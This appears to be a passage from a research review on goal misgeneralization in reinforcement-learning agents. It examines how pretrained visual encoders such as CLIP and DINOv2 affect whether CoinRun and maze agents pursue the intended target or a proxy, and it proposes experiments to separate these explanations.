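Fully fine-tuned encoders worked in the milder conditions but failed in the severe ones. Partial fine-tuning beat freezing and full fine-tuning in three of the four combinations of task and pretrained model, except for DINOv2 in the driving task, where the frozen version did best. Each agent had only three training runs, so small differences between these versions are weak evidence, but the drop in the from-scratch agents' performance is much too large to dismiss.

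When they failed, the from-scratch and fully fine-tuned agents tended to turn the camera away from the table. This was a capability failure, because an agent that does this isn't competently pursuing another goal. The pretrained encoder kept the agent able to do the task, which is a different benefit from giving it a better goal.

### The same house with different walls

*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) compares a model-based agent with one trained with PPO, both using the same frozen DINOv2 encoder. Each agent learned to find an object, such as a bed, in a simulated house. The researchers then changed the surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter, but kept the floor plan and the object's location. The table gives success rates over 25 training runs per agent.

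| Agent | Original house | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| PPO with MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

DINOv2 helped both kinds of agent, so planning with a learned model does not in itself rule out a benefit from pretraining. Srivastava and colleagues list three differences that might explain the negative result from Schneider and colleagues, but did not test them. Schneider and colleagues varied the scenes during training, used simulated scenes unlike these house interiors, and passed the frozen features through a single linear layer.

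MAE, another pretrained encoder, gave no advantage over learning from scratch. It is similar to M3AE, the encoder in Kim and colleagues' CoinRun agents, but learns from images alone, so the result may not carry over to M3AE. The result is still a reason not to treat one pretrained encoder as representative of all.

These comparisons also change the encoder's architecture. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) separates the effect of pretraining from that of architecture by training the same architectures from both pretrained and random weights. On the LIBERO robot tasks, the version with DINOv2 weights had an average success rate at least 14.9 points higher than every alternative. This is a much cleaner test of pretraining, but it measures task success, not which of two goals the agent chooses.

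### CLIP and DINOv2 on game images

Results from video games may be more relevant to CoinRun than results from bedrooms or roads, which look nothing like it. In *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained agents by behaviour cloning on recordings of people playing three games. They compared ten frozen pretrained encoders with twelve encoder variants trained from scratch on the same recordings.

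In Minecraft, the agent had one minute to chop down a tree. In the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, it stood still and aimed at approaching enemies. Each range below covers the average scores of all encoders of one kind.

| Encoder | Minecraft, success rate | Counter-Strike, kills per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game | 4.0–24.3% | 0.1–17.4 |
| CLIP | 11.3–19.3% | 2.9–6.0 |
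| DINOv2 | 22.3–32.0% | 3.0–5.5 |

The largest DINOv2 model did best in Minecraft, and a medium-sized one did best in Minecraft Dungeons. CLIP did worse than the best game-trained encoder in Minecraft and Counter-Strike. In Counter-Strike, the best game-trained encoder scored almost three times as high as the best pretrained one.

Pretraining helped least in Counter-Strike, the most realistic of the three games, so a gap between photographs and game graphics doesn't explain this pattern. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the enemies stand out too little from the grey background for pretrained encoders to represent them well. But *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) reports that CLIP and DINOv2 did poorly on a set of simulated robot tasks with cartoonish images, while ImageNet encoders were steadier. Performance on one set of game images is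 therefore a weak guide to performance on another, and neither study used CoinRun.

The video-game study also tested agents on the tasks they had trained for, and left new levels and new visual styles to future work. It measured how well an encoder supports imitation, so an agent could score high by pursuing either the intended goal or a proxy that works equally well in the game.

### Why a new background cannot separate the goals

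If the background of a CoinRun level changes from a bright sky to a dark cave while the coin stays at the right-hand end, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the right-hand end should both run right and avoid the obstacles. Both agents take the coin and get full reward.

Let an image be o = f(s, v), where s is the state of the level, including the positions of the character, coin and obstacles, and v is its appearance. The rewards for taking the coin and for reaching the end depend only on s, so changing v alone cannot separate them. Levels changed only in v are therefore non-distinguishing, in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms.

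Now suppose an agent trained from scratch fails to see some obstacles against the dark background and takes the coin in 50 of 100 levels, while a pretrained agent takes it in 90. These made-up results would show that pretraining made the agent more robust. But they would be the same whether both agents had learned to pursue the coin, both had learned to run right, or each had learned a different goal.

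Greater robustness could even increase the measured rate of goal misgeneralization. In a level with a new background and the coin halfway along, an agent that runs right but dies early counts as a capability failure. With a better encoder, it might survive, run past the coin and reach the end. It would then count as a case of goal misgeneralization because it was competent enough to pursue the proxy, even though its goal would be the same.

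A test can show whether an agent learned to seek an object or a place only if the target stays in one place during training and moves afterward. The table shows what the studies did instead.

| Study | Target in training | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Most tasks have no target to reach | Backgrounds, colours, textures and some shapes |
| Träuble and colleagues | Random position | Colour, shape and real camera images |
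| Schneider and colleagues | Varied positions in the object tasks | Held-out colours, sizes and arrangements |
| Jones and colleagues, robot arm | Random position within a square | New objects, positions just outside the square, and a new table texture |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Set by each game | No deliberate change |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Fixed position | Appearance only |

The house experiment comes closest to testing which goal an agent learns. Each agent trained in one house with the object always in the same place, so going to that place was a proxy for finding the object. The object stayed in that place in every test, so the 0.80 success rate with DINOv2 could come from an agent that recognizes a bed in a redecorated house or from one that recognizes the route to the bed's usual place.

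When Srivastava and colleagues changed only the target's appearance, replacing it with a different-looking object of the same type, the from-scratch PPO agent's success rate fell from 0.94 to 0.58. An agent that followed a remembered route and ignored the object should have been unaffected, so this agent was probably using the object's appearance in some way.

The agents with frozen encoders kept a success rate of at least 0.82 in the same test. They may have recognized the new object as another bed, or they may have paid little attention to the original bed. Moving the original bed to another room would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that had learned the bed's location would still go to the old room.

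## Colour, shape and position: which feature becomes the goal

In Maze II, an agent that has learned to reach a yellow diagonal line has to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Its choice should show whether it follows colour or shape.

An encoder could influence this choice by making one feature easier to learn than the other. Suppose a network already responds strongly to yellow but only weakly to diagonal lines. Early in training, small weight changes would be enough to send the agent towards yellow objects. Once the agent reliably reached the line this way, learning the shape would earn it little extra reward, so the updates that could teach it the shape would shrink. Researchers call this effect *gradient starvation*.

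### The yellow gem and the missing line

Langosco and colleagues found that their agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The agent moved competently apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, so it seemed to have learned to pursue the colour. A plausible reason is that the network receives each pixel's colour as input but has to compute shape from several pixels.

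Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found problems with this comparison. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that remained visible in the largest mazes covered only one to four pixels. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line.

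These visibility rates would favour the gem even if the agent had no preference. An agent that went to whichever object it could see, and picked at random when it saw both or neither, would choose the gem in (1 + 0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 65% of levels. The observed 89% is well above this, so visibility probably explains only part of the result.

### Detecting a target through one colour channel

To remove these differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, with no dead ends. They drew the objects in pure colours and ended the episode when the agent touched either one. Altogether, they trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

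The first experiment trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, then tested each on the same 1,000 levels, where it could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counted as a full preference for it. Most agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but were just as competent.

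The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had learned only to seek yellow objects, a green line should not have been more attractive than a red one.

The likely explanation is the way the image stores colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
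|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can find a yellow line through the red channel or the green channel. If it uses only the green channel, it can't detect a red line on a black background, so it sees only the gem. If it uses only the red channel, it can't detect a green line. An agent that appears to prefer colour over shape may therefore be going to the only object it can detect.

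Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, many agents had no strong preference, and the rest split about evenly. An agent's choice between these lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). The channel an agent uses therefore seems to matter a lot, though nearly half of the variation remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

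Another experiment fits the explanation less well. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. They expected no goal misgeneralization, but when they gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. They could not explain this result.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a white gem, only one competent agent strongly preferred the gem, even though the gem matched the training target's colour. So the 89% result doesn't support a general rule that agents trained from scratch prefer colour.

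### Preferences left by earlier goals

Brown and Young found that shape usually had more influence than colour. Their 108 main agents learned to reach objects in mazes eight squares wide. The training objects were black, red or blue, and each was a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Twelve agents trained on one object each. The other 96 began as copies of these agents and then trained on a second object.

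The researchers tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape. This gave 276 test environments, with 100 episodes in each. They then gave each object a score, V, much like a chess rating. The predicted probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its more frequent choice in the remaining quarter with 89.73% accuracy, excluding near-ties. This figure comes from a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It shows that each agent's choices were fairly consistent with one another, but not how well we could predict them from the agent's training.

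Whether shape had more influence than colour depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds. Black was an especially weak feature, which also lowered the average for colour. The maze walls were black too, so colour was a poor way to find a black target.

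Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, the first stage could also limit what the agent learned in the second. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Since it was already attracted to red objects, it had less to gain from learning the new shape.

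### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model describes each agent by ten hidden numbers, or *latent variables*, which change as it simulates training. If φ(o) is a list of ones and zeros marking the features of object o, and w contains the latent variables, the value of the object is

v(o) = φ(o)·S w.

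The matrix S is the same for all agents and controls how quickly they learn to value each feature. It also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. If an object is alone in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is e^v/(1 + e^v). When the simulation trains an agent on a target g without a second object present, each step moves w in the direction Sᵀφ(g). If w starts at zero, the value of any other object o is then proportional to

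φ(o)·SSᵀφ(g).

This quantity measures how similar o is to the target, giving more weight to features that the network learns easily. The fitted weights were 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 for a ring or plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black. The table applies the formula to two targets, using the fitted matrix.

| Training target | Similarity of a blue object with the same shape | Similarity of a red plus |
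|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Red diamond | 3.6 | 6.4 |

The same network should therefore follow shape after training on one target and colour after training on another. The model, with 57 shared parameters fitted to all the data, predicted the preferred object with 87.71% accuracy, again excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last training stage reached 77.28%, so earlier goals mattered. A version that used both stages but not their order reached 87.10%, which suggests that order had a small effect overall.

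### Why the two studies disagree

The colour preference in Maze II and the shape preference in Brown and Young's mazes come from quite different experiments.

| | Maze II | Simplified Maze II | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training target | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | Twelve combinations of colour and shape |
| Image size | 64 × 64 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
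| Width of one maze square | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Colours | Yellow mainly in two channels, red mainly in one | Pure colours, yellow in two channels | Red, blue and green in one channel each, plus black |
| Network | IMPALA, a residual convolutional network | IMPALA | A standard network with three convolutional layers |
| Usual preference | Yellow gem | Depends on the line's colour and the seed | Shape, with exceptions |

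Image size probably contributed to the original result, since a line one or two pixels long hardly has a shape. But it can't fully explain the result, because agents in the simplified maze had enough pixels to distinguish the two shapes, and most still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

The colour format may matter more. On a dark background, a red line disappears from the green channel. If the floor of Brown and Young's mazes is white, red and blue objects both appear as dark shapes in the green channel, so an agent could learn a shape from that channel without learning its colour. The networks also differ, and no experiment has changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

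All these agents started with random weights and learned their image features in the mazes. Brown and Young's first training stage differs from image pretraining because it rewards the agent for reaching another object. This could leave the agent with a habit of approaching blue things, whereas an encoder trained on photographs has learned to represent blue things but not to approach them. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. Their many training histories partly compensate for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that we shouldn't rely much on any single agent.

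### Colour and shape in pretrained encoders

The most direct test of colour against shape in a pretrained encoder comes from *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They used Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They gave it images of an object, a second object with the same shape and a third with the same colour, then checked which match was closer to the first object in the network's features. The shape match was closer in 68% of cases on a set of images from psychology experiments and in 97% on photographs from the web.

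The shape preference carried over when Ritter and colleagues froze Inception and trained a second network on its features to classify new objects from single examples. The second network chose the shape match 70% of the time on one image set and 100% on the other. Across 45 such networks, those built on encoders with a stronger shape preference tended to have a stronger preference themselves. A maze policy could plausibly inherit a frozen encoder's preference in the same way, although a policy trained by reward might use the features differently.

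Pretraining doesn't guarantee a particular preference, however. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 Inception networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks were almost equally accurate, but the strength of their shape preference varied on both image sets. Agents that share one downloaded encoder would all start from the same preference, so varying only the policy's seed could make pretraining's effect on their goals look more consistent than it is.

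In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained and random starting weights in the same network. The network had to decide whether two objects in an image were the same. In training, "same" pairs matched in colour, texture and shape, while "different" pairs differed in all three. The network could therefore solve the task using any one of these features, much as an agent could identify the target in Maze II by either its yellow colour or its line shape.

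The researchers then tested pairs of objects that matched in only some features. The table shows how often two versions of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image in patches, classified the paired objects as the same.

| Features that match | Random starting weights | CLIP starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 86% | 12% |
| Shape only | 15% | 1% |
| Colour and shape | 87% | 41% |
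| Colour and texture | 96% | 89% |
| Texture and shape | 16% | 9% |
| All three | 97% | 100% |

This is good evidence that pretraining can change which feature a network learns from ambiguous examples. The network with random weights relied almost entirely on colour. The CLIP network didn't accept colour alone, but it usually judged two objects to be the same if their colour and texture matched, even when their shapes differed.

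The effect also depended on the architecture. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, showed no bias towards colour or texture when trained from scratch but developed a slight one with CLIP pretraining. Since the agents in Maze II also use convolutional networks, the large change in the transformer may not carry over to them. Tartaglini and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained networks for these tests, so the results for frozen encoders could differ.

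### Shape against texture is a different test

Most other measurements compare shape with texture, for example by showing a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of about 60% for a large CLIP transformer and 21% for a CLIP ResNet-50. Fine-tuning another version of the large transformer on ImageNet reduced its shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%.

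*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also found that CLIP models had a stronger shape bias than models trained in other ways, and that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened it. Contrastive fine-tuning, which keeps CLIP's method of matching images to text, preserved the bias. How training adjusts an agent's encoder could therefore matter as much as which encoder the agent starts with.

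We can't infer a colour preference from these numbers. Even for texture, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that such tests show which cue a model follows when two conflict, not how much it normally relies on each. A model that gives the texture answer may still represent the shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measured how much models rely on each kind of feature by removing one kind at a time. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.924 without colour and 0.276 without local shape detail. CLIP scored 0.984 and 0.758 on the same tests. Both models scored higher without colour than without any other feature tested, so they seem to need colour least for recognizing everyday objects. A yellow line in a maze is different, because colour may be the easiest way to find it.

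The evidence on newer encoders is indirect. *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?* tested whether models could match related objects despite a misleading alternative. DINOv2 was right 80.00% of the time when the alternative shared the object's colour and 61.74% when it shared the shape, so similar shapes misled it more. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that adding the form of a written word changed CLIP's features more than adding colour did, but it tested words rather than objects.

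Both results are consistent with these encoders retaining colour and representing shape imperfectly. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found many neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond selectively to colour. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) concludes that CLIP and DINOv2 features don't contain full information about shape, because networks trained specifically to match shapes did much better.

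### A prediction for Maze II

Searches found no study that replaces the original encoder in Maze II with a pretrained one without using a written instruction. Kim and colleagues report Maze II scores with CLIP rewards, but those rewards came from a sentence naming the line.

A simple model connects the encoder measurements to the maze. Let z(o) be the vector that a frozen encoder produces for object o, and suppose the policy scores objects with a linear layer that starts near zero. Training on the yellow line moves that layer's weights towards z(yellow line). The policy should then prefer the red line if

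z(yellow line)·z(red line) > z(yellow line)·z(yellow gem).

This has the same form as the similarity in Brown and Young's model, except that image pretraining determines which features count most. It is also close to what Ritter and colleagues measured. It leaves out the walls, the background and any later layers that could combine features in other ways.

The table gives the resulting predictions. They are not experimental results.

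| Encoder | Relevant evidence | Predicted choice in Maze II |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet Inception, frozen | Shape matches were closer than colour matches | Red line |
| DINOv2, frozen | Similar shapes misled it more than similar colours | Red line, with low confidence |
| CLIP transformer, fine-tuned | It accepted matches in colour and texture despite different shapes | Yellow gem |
| CLIP transformer, frozen | Most tests compare shape with texture or use written words | No clear prediction |

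The CLIP prediction assumes that the gem's plain yellow surface matches in both colour and texture. If the encoder treats it as a different texture, only the colour matches. Tartaglini and colleagues' network rarely accepted matches in colour alone and accepted matches in shape alone even less often, so the agent might approach neither object with much confidence.

All these predictions could fail because the objects are so small. Even in an image 256 pixels wide, a square in the largest maze is only about 10 pixels across. If a transformer divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, one patch could contain the whole line and parts of the surrounding walls. Such images are much harder to interpret than photographs of single objects.

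The simplified maze would be a better test of the predictions. Researchers could compare a frozen pretrained encoder, a fine-tuned one and the same architecture with random starting weights, using many seeds for each. They should give each agent a choice between the yellow gem and a red, green or blue line. If an agent chose the green line but not the red one, it would probably be following a colour channel rather than the line's shape.

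### Position is a different kind of feature

These predictions don't extend to CoinRun or Maze I, where the proxy is a direction or a place. Brown and Young placed their targets at random, and Tartaglini and colleagues did the same with their pairs of objects, so neither study could test position against colour or shape. An encoder could have a strong bias towards shape over colour and still make position easy for the policy to learn.

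In CoinRun, the policy can learn much of the proxy by making "move right" more likely in every frame. Adding a constant to that action's score would do this without using any feature of the image.

Maze I probably requires more from the encoder. Its mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, so the top right corner can appear at different places on the screen. The agent has to locate the corner relative to the walls and then find a route to it. A pretrained encoder that represents walls and layouts well could make this proxy easier to learn, and one that represents the cheese well could do the same for the intended goal.

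CoinRun also provides evidence that an encoder alone doesn't determine the goal. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the actor and critic shared one encoder but learned different proxies from its features. The actor's proxy was moving right, and the critic's was the end wall.

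## Whether the agent perceives the target it ignores

The standard agent in *CoinRun* kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent. It may have ignored the coin because the network doesn't represent it, in which case the network's internal activity would be much the same with or without a coin on the screen. Or the network may represent the coin, but the policy doesn't act on it.

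A pretrained encoder could directly fix a failure to represent the coin. It might still help if the network trained from scratch already represents the coin, for example by making the coin more prominent while the policy is learning, but this is much less certain.

For an agent without memory, the two explanations have a simple relationship. Let c be the coin's position, s everything else about the level, z the encoder's output and a the agent's action. The action depends on the image only through z, so the information they carry about the coin satisfies

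I(c; a | s) ≤ I(c; z | s).

The agent can respond to the coin only if z contains information about it. But even if z specifies the coin's exact position, the agent's action might not depend on that information.

Researchers can test whether a network represents a fact, such as the coin's position, with a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict that fact from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is available. To find out whether the policy uses it, researchers have to change the activity and check whether the agent's moves change too.

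### A helper that reads the agent's features

The main evidence that the agent does not represent the target comes from Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one PPO agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, where it could ask the expert to choose its next move.

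In the first tests, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain about its next move. It asked mostly at the far right wall and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. This doesn't show whether the agent perceived the coin, because an agent that perceived the coin but ignored it would be as sure of its moves as one that didn't perceive it.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which fits the smallest sphere around the training observations and measures how far each new observation is from the centre. One version used the screen image and the other used the agent's penultimate layer, the last one before the scores for each move. Neither did better than asking for help at random times. The requests based on the penultimate layer showed no correlation with the appearance of a coin. But a detector can evidently miss the coin even when its input contains it,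 since the version with the full image also did poorly, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

The most informative test used a helper trained by reinforcement learning on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, the helper decided whether the agent or the expert should choose the move. The table shows how often two versions of the helper called on the expert.

| Helper's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
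|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the screen image consistently called on the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The helper given the agent's features called on the expert near ledges, wherever the coin was. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this strategy worked without any information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

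I think the result supports the weaker conclusion that the coin is not prominent in the penultimate layer. If it were, the helper would have had an obvious cue for when to call on the expert. But the helper learned to earn reward rather than to report the coin's position, and it may never have needed a fainter signal because the ledge strategy worked well enough. Trinh and colleagues do not report probing directly for the coin.

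They also tested only one late layer. Training does little to preserve information about the coin that far into the network if the agent's moves don't depend on it, but earlier layers could still represent it. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) found features in a hidden layer of a CoinRun agent that detect various objects in the game. But a feature that seems to detect coins in ordinary levels might only detect a coin next to a wall, and researchers would have to move the coin to find out.

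### A critic that responds to the wall

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also calculated how much a small change to each pixel would change the critic's estimate. The end wall had a large influence, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally did too. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the coin may still affect the estimate somewhat, but too weakly or inconsistently to show up in the averages.

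The experiment with the permeable end wall shows more clearly that an agent can represent something without acting on it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, so the network shared by the critic and actor must have carried some information that distinguished this position. The actor received the same features but ran through the wall every time.

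The actor could be ignoring information about the coin in the same way. But the critic's estimates clearly indicate that the shared network represents the end of the level, and there is no equally clear sign that it represents the coin. The CoinRun evidence therefore best fits a weak representation of the coin, at least in the later layers.

### A maze network that tracks the cheese

Evidence from a maze agent points the other way. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese at a random spot in the top right of the maze, in this case within a region of 5 by 5 squares.

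The test used about 5,200 mazes with the cheese outside that region and a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close to the fork and to the top right corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter in addition to the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how quickly the agent can get its reward.

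Halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. By inspecting these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with activity that followed the cheese around the maze. To check whether the policy used them, they replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze:

- If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases.
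- If the cheese was in different places, it changed in 40% of cases.

The difference shows that the policy uses these channels partly to locate the cheese, and the 11% figure shows that they also carry other information. The 40% figure probably understates their influence, because cheese in a new place can still require the same move at the fork.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing a single number out of 32,768. When they set one activation in a cheese-tracking channel to a high value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect across the maze, they used the average probability of the moves on the direct path to a target square,

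P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i. In mazes 13 squares wide, the mean of P over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network probably track it too.

The edits often failed when the target was far from the path to the top right corner. They also often failed when Mini and colleagues copied in the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese far from its training region. The network then contained a signal for cheese in a distant square, but the agent usually ignored it and went towards the top right. This is good evidence that the network can represent the cheese without the agent pursuing it, though Mini and colleagues do not report separately how well the channels track the cheese when the agent heads for the corner.

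Another experiment suggests that a stronger representation of the cheese may not be enough to make the agent pursue it. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's activity with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the cheese were hidden, but adding an extra copy of it had no effect on that likelihood. A pretrained encoder might have the same limit, but because it would be present while the policy was learning, it could have effects that an edit to a trained network can't.

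### Why the two agents may differ

The maze agents had more incentive than the CoinRun agents to represent their target. In CoinRun, the coin was always beside the end wall during training. In the mazes, the cheese's position varied within a region of up to 25 squares, so an agent that only went to the corner would often have missed it.

The network trained with the cheese always in the corner would be a closer match to CoinRun. Mini and colleagues report that this network, and another trained with the cheese in a 2 by 2 region, did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. They do not report whether either network had channels that tracked the cheese.

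The measurements also come from different parts of the networks. The cheese-tracking channels are halfway through the maze network, where the activity still has the layout of an image. Even a convolutional network with random weights would probably show some activity at the cheese's position there. The CoinRun agent's penultimate layer has no such map of the screen. Each agent could therefore represent its target in the middle of the network and lose much of that information later.

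There is little other evidence to settle this. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* analyses an agent in Heist, a game with keys and locked doors, and calls replication in other environments and architectures the most critical future work.

### Hidden states in successful and failed runs

Kim and colleagues compared the hidden states of two agents, InstructRL and ARP, to see whether an agent's hidden states differed between runs that reached the coin and runs that missed it. ARP is their own agent, which uses a reward from CLIP. A hidden state here is the output of the policy's transformer at one time step.

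Their measure compares two runs as follows:

1. Take a time step i in the first run and find the step j in the second run with the most similar hidden state.
2. Starting from j, find the step k in the first run with the most similar hidden state.
3. Count step i as a match if k is at most one step away from i.

The experiment used ten CoinRun test levels with different coin positions and compared the last ten time steps of each run. The table shows the percentage of steps that matched, averaged over three seeds.

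| Pair of runs | InstructRL | ARP, frozen CLIP | ARP, fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes, different levels | 22.66% | 24.75% | 29.07% |
| Two failures, different levels | 14.12% | 24.95% | 24.29% |
| Success and failure, same level | 35.09% | 30.18% | 5.65% |

The last row has the largest difference. Steps in InstructRL's successful and failed runs of the same level matched fairly often, as we would expect if the agent ran right in both and happened to touch the coin in one. With fine-tuned CLIP, few steps matched. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent can distinguish behaviour that reaches the goal from misleading behaviour.

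But the measure can't show that the agent represents the coin. A successful run ends at the coin, while a failed one may end at the far wall or at an obstacle. The final screens differ, so the hidden states could differ even if the agent doesn't specifically represent the coin. The measure also treats all failures alike, whether the agent died or ran past the coin.

ARP's transformer also receives the return as an input, so if the returns differ between a success and a failure, its hidden states can differ even if the policy doesn't use the return. We also can't use the comparison to learn about pretrained encoders, because all three agents process the screen with the same M3AE model.

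The figure of 5.65% is also too low for the method as described. Among all pairs of steps from two ten-step runs, one pair has the most similar hidden states. Each step in that pair is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least one step in ten has to match, and the score can't be below 10%. If k were chosen at random, the score would be about

(8 × 3 + 2 × 2)/100 = 28%,

because the eight middle steps each have three acceptable values of k and the two end steps have two. Most of the published scores are close to this or below it.

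Kim and colleagues may have searched for nearest neighbours over longer runs and counted matches only in the last ten steps, which would allow a score below 10%. They presumably scored all the agents in the same way, so the fall from 35.09% to 5.65% probably reflects a real change in the hidden states, but I would put little weight on the size of the fall.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

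None of these studies changes only the encoder's weights while measuring both how the agent represents the target and which goal it pursues. A suitable experiment would train four versions of one agent in CoinRun, all with the same architecture and no written instruction.

| Version | Encoder's starting weights | Encoder during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Frozen |
| From scratch | Random | Trained on the game |
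| Pretrained, frozen | Pretrained | Frozen |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned | Pretrained | Trained further on the game |

The random version is mainly a control for the probe. It shows how much information about the coin an untrained encoder preserves.

The researchers should compare the other versions at the same skill level, for example when each succeeds in 90% of new levels with the coin in its usual place. This would avoid the problem with Kim and colleagues' from-scratch reward model, which also made the agent less competent. Some versions may need more training to reach 90%, and the researchers should report how much training each needed, because longer training could affect which goal an agent learns.

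Next, researchers would freeze each agent's weights and train two probes to predict the coin's position, one from the encoder's output and one from the penultimate layer. The probes should use levels with randomly placed coins, since otherwise they could predict the coin's position from the wall's. Pairs of images that differ only in the coin's position would rule out other cues, such as ledges. Measuring how much the agent's action probabilities change between the two images would also show whether the policy uses the coin.

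In the behavioural test, the researchers would count coins collected, level ends reached and capability failures separately, first with a visible coin and then with an invisible one.

Finally, they would vary the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, for example 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The most useful comparisons are probably below 2%, since 2% was enough to make a large difference for the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained from scratch.

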